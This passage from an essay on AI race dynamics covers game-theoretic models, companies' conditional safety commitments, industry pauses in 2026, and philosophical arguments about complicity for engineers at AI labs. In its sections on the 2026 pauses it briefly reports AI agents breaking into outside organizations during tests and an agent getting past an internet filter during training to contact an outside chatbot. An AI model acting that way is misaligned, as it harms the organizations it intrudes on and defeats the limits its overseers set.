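| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
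| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

They think a race is so dangerous for several reasons. Even if researchers learned to make AGI follow its makers' intentions, somebody could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Laws and institutions also adapt slowly. A race makes much safety research less useful too, because discovering a dangerous ability in a test achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

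They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. The winner might need to be several generations ahead, and a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the computers that run it.

These arguments don't by themselves make restraint worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the third row, but with those payoffs racing still never does worse than holding back. The conclusion depends on the last step, in which they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because countries could cooperate on safety, check each other's compliance and punish violations. Two countries that slowed down without an agreement would not get all of these benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on the order of their numbers, not the exact values, so the 33% is only illustrative.

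In a footnote, they consider what would happen if a catastrophe were much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff when both raced were −1, and racing alone were still worth 4, a country should hold back whenever its rival was more than 50% likely to race. Refusal would then make sense even if nobody copied it, because it would avoid a two-sided race. But the more confident a country was of its rival's restraint, the more tempted it would be to race, so trust would no longer help.

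Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, which is the situation in Tan's model. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race between governments. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

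In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, judging by its public statements and behaviour. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in a desperate race. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke a real one, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit.

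However, public behaviour is limited evidence because it may not reveal a secret programme, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The evidence also comes from governments, while companies compete to release better models, so the most direct way to find out whether companies copy one another's restraint is to look at what they have promised and done.

### Promises that depend on what others do

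A conditional commitment is a promise of restraint that applies only if others hold back too, or that lapses if they don't. It gives a company a middle position between joining a race and holding back alone. Suppose a company in the two-party game promises to hold back if, and only if, its rival does. The rival then gets 3 by holding back or 1 by racing, so it should hold back, even if racing alone would have been worth 4.

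A company's promise to hold back can lead a rival to follow only if the rival believes it and each company can see what the other is doing. One of them also has to go first, because if each promises to hold back once the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their word.

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in 2018. Askell and colleagues recount that it pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI first. The promise addressed the right problem, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival's values were suitable, and a company in second place has a strong incentive to decide that they are not.

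More recent clauses are about safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change to its own safeguards, judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI may change these conditions by rewriting the framework.

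Google DeepMind is vaguer in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It argues that some protections do society much less good unless other developers adopt them too, and says its own adoption may depend on whether they do. Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, starts from the lower standard.

Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets a signatory avoid some independent testing if its model is at least about as safe as another model that has already met the code's conditions. In principle the other model could be a rival's, but the company would need detailed knowledge of how the rival built and protected it.

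| Document | What others' conduct can change | If the company cannot tell what others are doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's careless release | The higher standard stays |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google may not adopt some protections if others do not | Google decides |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic raises its standard if rivals do as much | The lower standard usually stays |
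| EU code | A company may need less outside testing if a comparable model is safe enough | The company tests in full |

The right-hand column matters because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. When the facts are unclear, OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter rule in place, while Anthropic's keeps the looser one. But Anthropic's clause gives rivals more reason to improve, because a company that strengthens its safeguards can expect Anthropic to strengthen some of its own. OpenAI's clause offers no such incentive.

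A company's threat to relax its safeguards if its rival does could encourage restraint. In a repeated game, each company holds back partly because it knows the other would otherwise retaliate. But an AI company that retaliates by weakening its safeguards endangers the public as well as its rival. The threat also has no effect on a rival that doesn't believe in the danger, and such a rival is the most likely to be careless.

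Such clauses can also make every company's precautions depend on the least careful one. One of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay applies only if every competitor with a comparable model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. If five such competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show this, the chance that all five could would be only about 33%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival sets a very low minimum if that rival is very careless.

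There is some evidence that when one company gives itself permission to relax its commitments, others do the same. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. They may have copied one another, or written similar clauses because they faced similar competition. Laws can limit this, because a company can't excuse breaking a legal standard by pointing to a rival that ignores it.

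### What companies copied from 2023 to early 2026

After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. No law required these documents, so they are fairly good evidence that companies copied Anthropic. But the companies were also responding to governments. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry.

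Public pressure explains more of what came next. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts around that deadline. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish one, so a company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law.

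More companies began publishing documents that set out their thresholds, which was much easier than pausing. The documents still had some value because they gave employees and outsiders something to hold the companies to. But they did not give Anthropic enough confidence in its rivals to keep its pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. This is the clearest case on record of a company changing its rules because of what it expected others to do, and the change made its rules weaker.

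### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold until 28 August.

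Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The two pauses overlapped, but neither company needed the other's example, since both had incidents of their own to deal with. One company's disclosure may have made it easier for the other to admit what had happened. Other developers kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental one on 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its two-week pause. A release is weak evidence of whether a company has slowed its training, because the company may have trained the model weeks or months earlier. Still, DeepSeek's release doesn't suggest that OpenAI's pause had spread across the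 industry.

These pauses count against one of Tan's predictions. He expects accidents short of extinction to have little effect on a race unless they change the payoffs, and thinks they may even speed it up if each side trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. The companies slowed down after their accidents, but his model can allow for this because an accident also damages the responsible company's reputation and may expose it to lawsuits. If that is why they paused, a rival that had no accident would have had much less reason to pause.

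### Amodei's offer and the responses to it

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

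Of all these events, this comes closest to one company following another's restraint. Anthropic acted first, and within days OpenAI promised the same measure and described it as a match. However, OpenAI was under a lot of pressure at the time. A senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention to both companies. Altman also matched only the easiest of the three steps. Evaluators can make a company's claims easier to check, which would help with any later agreement, but a company can admit them without delaying any of its models. Musk expressed support but did not commit his company to anything.

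Meta did not support a coordinated slowdown. On 15 September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. Rendall and colleagues quote his August essay, which favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta's delay shows that a company can reject coordination and still hold a model back. It is not evidence that Meta was matching another company's restraint, because Zuckerberg attributed the delay to concerns about Meta's own model.

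OpenAI slowed down again later that month by pausing training of its top models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up much more by taking these steps than by admitting evaluators, and it took them less than three weeks after Altman's pledge. But the reasons it gave for both concerned its own systems.

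On 29 September, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Meta had just rejected a joint slowdown, which suggests that a government can sometimes get a common promise from companies that would not follow a rival's example. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not require anyone to slow down.

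### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a better test. Public alarm may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic had no new incident to deal with and took this costly step before its rivals had agreed to do the same.

The delay would count as leading others only if a rival postponed comparable work without a new accident or legal duty to explain the decision. The rival would have to do this before January, when Anthropic plans to start training, because any rival that held back after that would be doing so alone.

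## Whether responsibility depends on making a difference

A company that holds back may change very little if its rivals don't do the same, and so may an engineer who refuses the work if someone else takes the job. Some people would refuse anyway, because they think it matters who does a harmful thing as well as how much harm results. Others think this puts a clear conscience ahead of other people's welfare. Philosophers had argued about the question for decades, mostly using examples about weapons and murder, before anyone applied it to AI.

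### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain on his wife is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

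Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to take the job. In a similar case, Jim is visiting a small South American town where an army captain is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one, and utilitarians would tell Jim to accept.

Williams objects mainly to how utilitarians reach these answers. They treat George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among millions, and they hold him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thinks each person is specially responsible for his own actions, which come from the commitments on which he has built his life. If he dropped those commitments whenever other people's plans changed the utilitarian calculation, he would be little more than a channel for those plans.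 Williams calls this an attack on integrity, in the old sense of wholeness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that Williams didn't claim to have shown that George must refuse. Readers often think he did, but he supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim, and he didn't assert that any kind of act is wrong whatever the consequences. His argument gives George a reason to refuse that is more than a matter of taste, so "somebody worse will do it" can't settle the question alone. It doesn't show how much that reason weighs against a more dangerous weapon.

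The engineer also differs from George in that she would do good by excelling at her job, whereas he would do so mainly by being half-hearted at his. She may have built her life around preventing a catastrophe, in which case joining could express her integrity as much as refusing could. She would have more reason to worry if the company later moved her to a team that makes the system more powerful.

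### Small harms and replaceable people

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover takes consequences more seriously than Williams does, but he doesn't think they always support the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". He distinguishes it from the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter.

Glover answers the second excuse with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate, which holds 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about this, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each bandit still takes 100 beans, or one lunch, and the villagers are as hungry as before, but he believes he has harmed no one because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, each person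 is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share.

This principle doesn't apply to the chemist whom somebody else would replace, because his refusal would leave the total harm unchanged. Glover thinks such a person should look at the side effects of taking the job:

- He could look for more useful research instead, which the other applicants might not do.
- By refusing on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues.
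- He can campaign against the work more effectively from outside, since people would suspect an employee of hypocrisy.
- If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Williams expects side effects to matter much less. He thinks George is too obscure to set an example, and that other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover accepts that side effects will not always decide the matter. If the chemist has little influence, a large family and no other prospects, side effects may favour taking the job.

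Some people would refuse even then. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that keeping oneself pure in this way may harm others. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel begins to pull her out with an onion that she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

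He also suggests that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. One can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he made the wrong choice. The same could be true of an engineer who turns down a job in which she would have made the world safer, so her friends' admiration for her refusal doesn't show that it was right.

### Harms that people cause together

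*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a stronger argument against the replaceable person's excuse. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man's act made any difference, so anyone who judges each act only by its own effects has to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit thinks that conclusion is absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself.

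Parfit then has to say who belongs to the responsible group. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire is not one of his killers. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in the shooting is X and Y.

Two further cases bear on people who join in creating a hazard. In the first, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit counts both as members of the group that harms him, because he would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the second, X gives him the same poison, but Y can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill Parfit immediately and painlessly. Y does it only because Parfit is already dying. Since Y would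 have left him alone if X had not poisoned him, Parfit counts X alone as the group that harms him, and thinks Y does what he ought to do.

This suggests asking whether an AI company would stop if its rivals did. A company that would build dangerous AI anyway is like Y in the first poisoning, and it can't excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. A company that takes part only because the danger is already coming, and reduces that danger, has a much better defence.

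The defence works best for a company whose rivals would carry on regardless. Suppose instead there are only two companies, and each truthfully says it would stop if the other did. If each could see the other stop in time, either could have ended the danger by stopping. Each is therefore a group of one by Parfit's definition, and its act did make a difference.

Kagan (2011) describes a wider set of cases, in which the result is bad if enough people do something, yet no single act seems to matter. Sometimes this appearance is misleading because each act has a small chance of making a great difference. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. With many reactors, each with many parts that could fail on any day, the risks add up, as they do over Häggström's repeated releases, and a catastrophe soon becomes likely. Someone who says she makes no difference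 to AI usually means that she probably makes none, which still leaves a chance of doing great good or great harm.

### Gentle murder

People who think a project should not exist often still want it to be as safe as possible. This seems reasonable, but it is surprisingly hard to state without contradiction. In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester showed why with a puzzle about a man called Smith, who is going to murder a man called Jones. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) sets out the steps. In slightly simpler words, they are:

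1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. Therefore Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Anyone who murders gently also murders.
6. Therefore Smith ought to murder Jones.

The last line contradicts the first. The step from the fifth line to the sixth relies on a standard rule of the logic of obligation, that a person who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it logically involves. Forrester suggested that logicians might have to give up this rule. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) calls that a desperate conclusion and argues that the puzzle is not nearly so deep.

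Duties like the one in the second line apply only after somebody has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that people need such duties because it matters how they make the best of a bad situation. One common solution treats the second line as a comparison among murders. Sparing Jones is best, but a gentle murder is better than a cruel one. Smith ought to choose the gentle murder over the cruel one, but it doesn't follow that he ought to commit either.

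A company that should not be building a dangerous system is in Smith's position. While it builds the system, it ought to install filters, test for dangerous abilities and guard against theft. A critic who wants the project closed can consistently demand these precautions. But they don't show that the company is permitted to build the system. Nor can the company treat its decision to build as fixed, since it could still decide otherwise.

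The company will finish the system whatever the engineer does, so she is more like a pharmacist than like Smith. The pharmacist knows that Smith is going to kill Jones with an axe and can't stop him, but could give him a painless poison to use instead. Smith's duty to be gentle doesn't settle whether the pharmacist may help. If Smith is certain to kill Jones, the poison spares Jones some pain. But if Smith might have lost his nerve with the axe, Jones could die only because the pharmacist helped. The engineer should similarly ask whether her safeguards only make the system less harmful or also remove doubts that might have stopped the company from releasing it.

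### What one will really do

An engineer may join a company planning to resign if it becomes reckless. Whether this plan justifies joining depends partly on whether she will carry it out. Rotblat left the atomic bomb project when his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than letting somebody else review the book. According to **possibilism**, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course he could take. According to **actualism**, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he ought to decline, because of what he would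 actually do if he accepted.

For the engineer, suppose the total risk depends on her choices as follows.

| What she does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Refuses the job | 30% |
| Joins, and resigns publicly if the company becomes reckless | 28% |
| Joins, and stays whatever happens | 31% |

A possibilist would tell her to join, since she is able to follow the best plan. An actualist would ask how likely she is to resign when the time comes. If p is that chance, joining gives an average risk of

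28% × p + 31% × (1 − p)

which is below 30% only if p is more than one in three.

Possibilists complain that actualism lets people escape a duty through their own faults. It frees the professor from writing the review because he is lazy, and a company could argue that it should never promise to pause because it would only break the promise. Actualists reply that following possibilist advice may bring about the worst outcome on the list. Both complaints are fair. The engineer would be unwise to ignore her own weaknesses when she decides, but she can also do something about them. Saving enough money to live on for a year and telling her friends which events would make her leave would make her more likely to keep to her plan.

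The dispute is mainly about a person's own future choices. Both sides can usually accept that George should treat the other chemist's zeal as a fact, since he doesn't control it. Each company can likewise treat its rivals' conduct as a fact, but the companies together choose whether to race. If three companies could stop by agreement, they can't defend racing by predicting that they will race. Parfit adds that a person who does the best she can alone may still fall short, because she should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better and whether she could persuade it. On this view, the head of a company has to seriously try to reach an agreement before citing the conduct of rivals.

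### Degrees of complicity

People who ask whether the engineer would be complicit usually expect a yes or a no. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they weigh four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is for her own act, which depends on whether she acted freely, knew that she was contributing, and knew that the main act was wrong
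- how much she contributes, which depends among other things on how essential her part is, how directly it leads to the wrong, and whether she can undo it
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose

They combine these in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows how they interact. Someone who knowingly contributes can be to blame even if she hates what the wrongdoer is doing, and a person who shares the wrongdoer's purpose is to blame even if her contribution turns out to be tiny. Lepora and Goodin also count a contribution that could have been essential to the wrong, even if the wrong would have happened without it. A replaceable person is therefore still complicit, though less so than someone the project needs.

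In their account, this blame has to be weighed against the good a contribution does. A contribution can be wrong in one respect and still be the right thing to do, if it achieves enough good and there is no way to achieve that good with less complicity. The engineer would act freely and knowingly, and the possible harm is enormous, so she can't dismiss her complicity just because her part is small. If she really lowers the risk, she may be right to accept some complicity, but she can't claim that her good intentions have removed it.

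### The Rwandan refugee camps

Lepora and Goodin use the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide as a detailed example. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army defeated the government, about two million people fled, more than a million of them to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). In the first month, cholera and dysentery killed about 50,000 people around the Zairean town of Goma.

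Aid agencies brought the epidemics under control, but the organizers of the genocide had fled with the refugees and soon ran many of the camps. They exaggerated the number of residents to get extra food, sold some of it, and taxed the wages of refugees who worked for the agencies. They also threatened and sometimes killed people who wanted to go home, and their soldiers and militias trained to return to Rwanda.

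In November 1994, the French section of MSF decided to withdraw. It argued that aid was feeding and financing the people who had carried out the genocide, giving them authority over the other refugees and helping them prepare for another war. By then the worst of the medical emergency had passed, so leaving would lead to fewer deaths than it would have in July.

Most agencies stayed. They pointed out that the camps held hundreds of thousands of children and many adults who had killed nobody. Armed men would be the last to go hungry if the food stopped. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, also had a legal duty to protect refugees, so it could not simply leave. The Belgian and Dutch sections of MSF stayed at first, hoping to improve conditions and speak out from inside, but withdrew in 1995.

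The French withdrawal did not close the camps or remove the militias, because other agencies were ready to carry on the work. UNHCR asked for an international force to separate the fighters from the refugees, but governments would not provide one, so in 1995 UNHCR paid about 1,500 Zairean soldiers to keep order. The soldiers reduced crime in the camps but did not disarm the militias, who continued to raid Rwanda.

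In late 1996 the Rwandan army and its Congolese allies attacked the camps. More than 600,000 refugees returned to Rwanda. Hundreds of thousands of others fled deeper into Zaire, where tens of thousands died from violence, hunger and disease. The agencies that stayed had kept many people alive for two years but also helped sustain the camps from which the militias fought. Nobody knows how many deaths an earlier joint withdrawal would have caused or prevented, since the agencies never attempted one.

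Fiona Terry was leading the French section's work in the Tanzanian camps when the section withdrew. In *Condemned to Repeat?* (2002), she argues that humanitarian aid can defeat its own purpose by strengthening the people who cause the suffering. The decision to withdraw helped make aid agencies take this danger seriously, but this did little for the refugees who needed doctors at the time.

Lepora and Goodin's factors imply that the agencies were not equally complicit. None of them shared the militias' purpose, and by November 1994 all could know who controlled the camps. But an agency that let the camp leaders distribute its food gave them money and power, while a doctor who treated a child for cholera gave them very little of either. In an AI company, a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws differs in a similar way from a manager who raises money for the next model.

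The case also shows that the answer can change while the work stays the same. In July, leaving the camps would have meant abandoning people in the middle of an epidemic. By November, the agencies' help was saving fewer lives but was still useful to the militias. Similarly, an engineer who was right to join may find two years later that others have learned to do her work and that the company values her presence mainly for the sake of its reputation.

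### Whether a sincere belief is enough

AI researchers have argued online about how far good intentions excuse someone who works at a leading AI company. An Anthropic employee who helps make its models more capable said that most people at these companies are not knowingly breaking a moral rule, because they don't believe their work does the harm critics expect. The employee thought the job reduced the risk of human extinction, but saw about a 25% chance that taking it was a terrible mistake.

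A critic replied that ignorance does not remove responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud has still helped rob its customers, and ought to help repair the damage. The employee accepted that it was reasonable to accuse many people at AI companies of negligence or wilful ignorance, but objected to calling them evil.

They were partly answering different questions. A sincere belief, especially one formed carefully, can reduce the blame a person deserves for a harmful act, but it doesn't make the act harmless. It also excuses less when she knows she may be wrong. Suppose the employee's work has a 75% chance of lowering the total risk by 1 percentage point and a 25% chance of raising it. The work is then worthwhile on average only if it would raise the risk by less than 3 points. If she foresaw that she might be making a terrible mistake, she can't later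 plead ignorance and can only argue that the risk was worth taking.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rule against building a "doomsday machine" has exceptions. One side compared it to the rule against murder. If several people are planning to kill Bob, nobody may join them, even with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. The other side compared building the machine to performing a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The first side replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, which AI companies don't have.

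Neither comparison fits the engineer well. Unlike Bob's would-be killers, she is trying to prevent a catastrophe, but unlike the surgeon, she would be helping the people creating the danger. She is closer to the surgeon if she tests the system for dangerous flaws, but the comparison with murder becomes harder to dismiss if she makes the system more powerful, hoping her employer will use that power well.

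### Prohibitions that give way

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. Few would apply this without exception, since that would mean refusing to tell one lie to save a million lives. **Threshold deontology** is a compromise in which a prohibition applies only until enough is at stake. On this view, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, but perhaps permissible to kill one to save a city.

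In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If a person may break the rule to save 1,000 people, it seems strange that she may not break it to save 999. A defender can answer that many real boundaries are vague, and that the population of a city is clearly above this threshold.

Catastrophic risks raise a different problem, because the lives that would justify breaking the rule are the same lives that the rule protects. An AI company may say that with so many people in danger, it can't refuse to take part just to avoid doing wrong, while someone who wants it to stop can say that nobody may gamble with that many lives. Each side thinks the threshold has been passed, and putting more lives at risk strengthens both arguments equally.

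The wording of the rule against contributing can determine whether the engineer may take the job. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Her safety work would lower its probability by 1.5 percentage points, but the side effects of her work would raise it by 0.5 points. On average, she would prevent 1.5 million deaths and cause 500,000, a net saving of one million lives. If the rule stops applying once 100,000 lives are at stake, she is allowed to take the job.

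If the catastrophe would kill only 1,000 people and everything else stayed the same, she would prevent 15 deaths on average and cause 5, and the same rule would forbid her to take part. A fixed threshold therefore makes joining a project easier to justify the more people the project could kill, much as a limit on marginal risk is easier to meet when the world is already in great danger.

One could avoid this by setting the threshold as a ratio, so that a person may contribute to a danger only if she expects to prevent, say, ten times as much harm as she causes. The size of the catastrophe would then make no difference, and the engineer, who prevents three times as much harm as she causes, would have to refuse in both cases. A utilitarian would object that a million more people would die on average if she refused. A defender of the ratio could reply that her figures are guesses, and that people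 who want to take part tend to guess in their own favour. A ratio of ten to one leaves a wide margin for wishful thinking, but it also rules out some work that would have helped.
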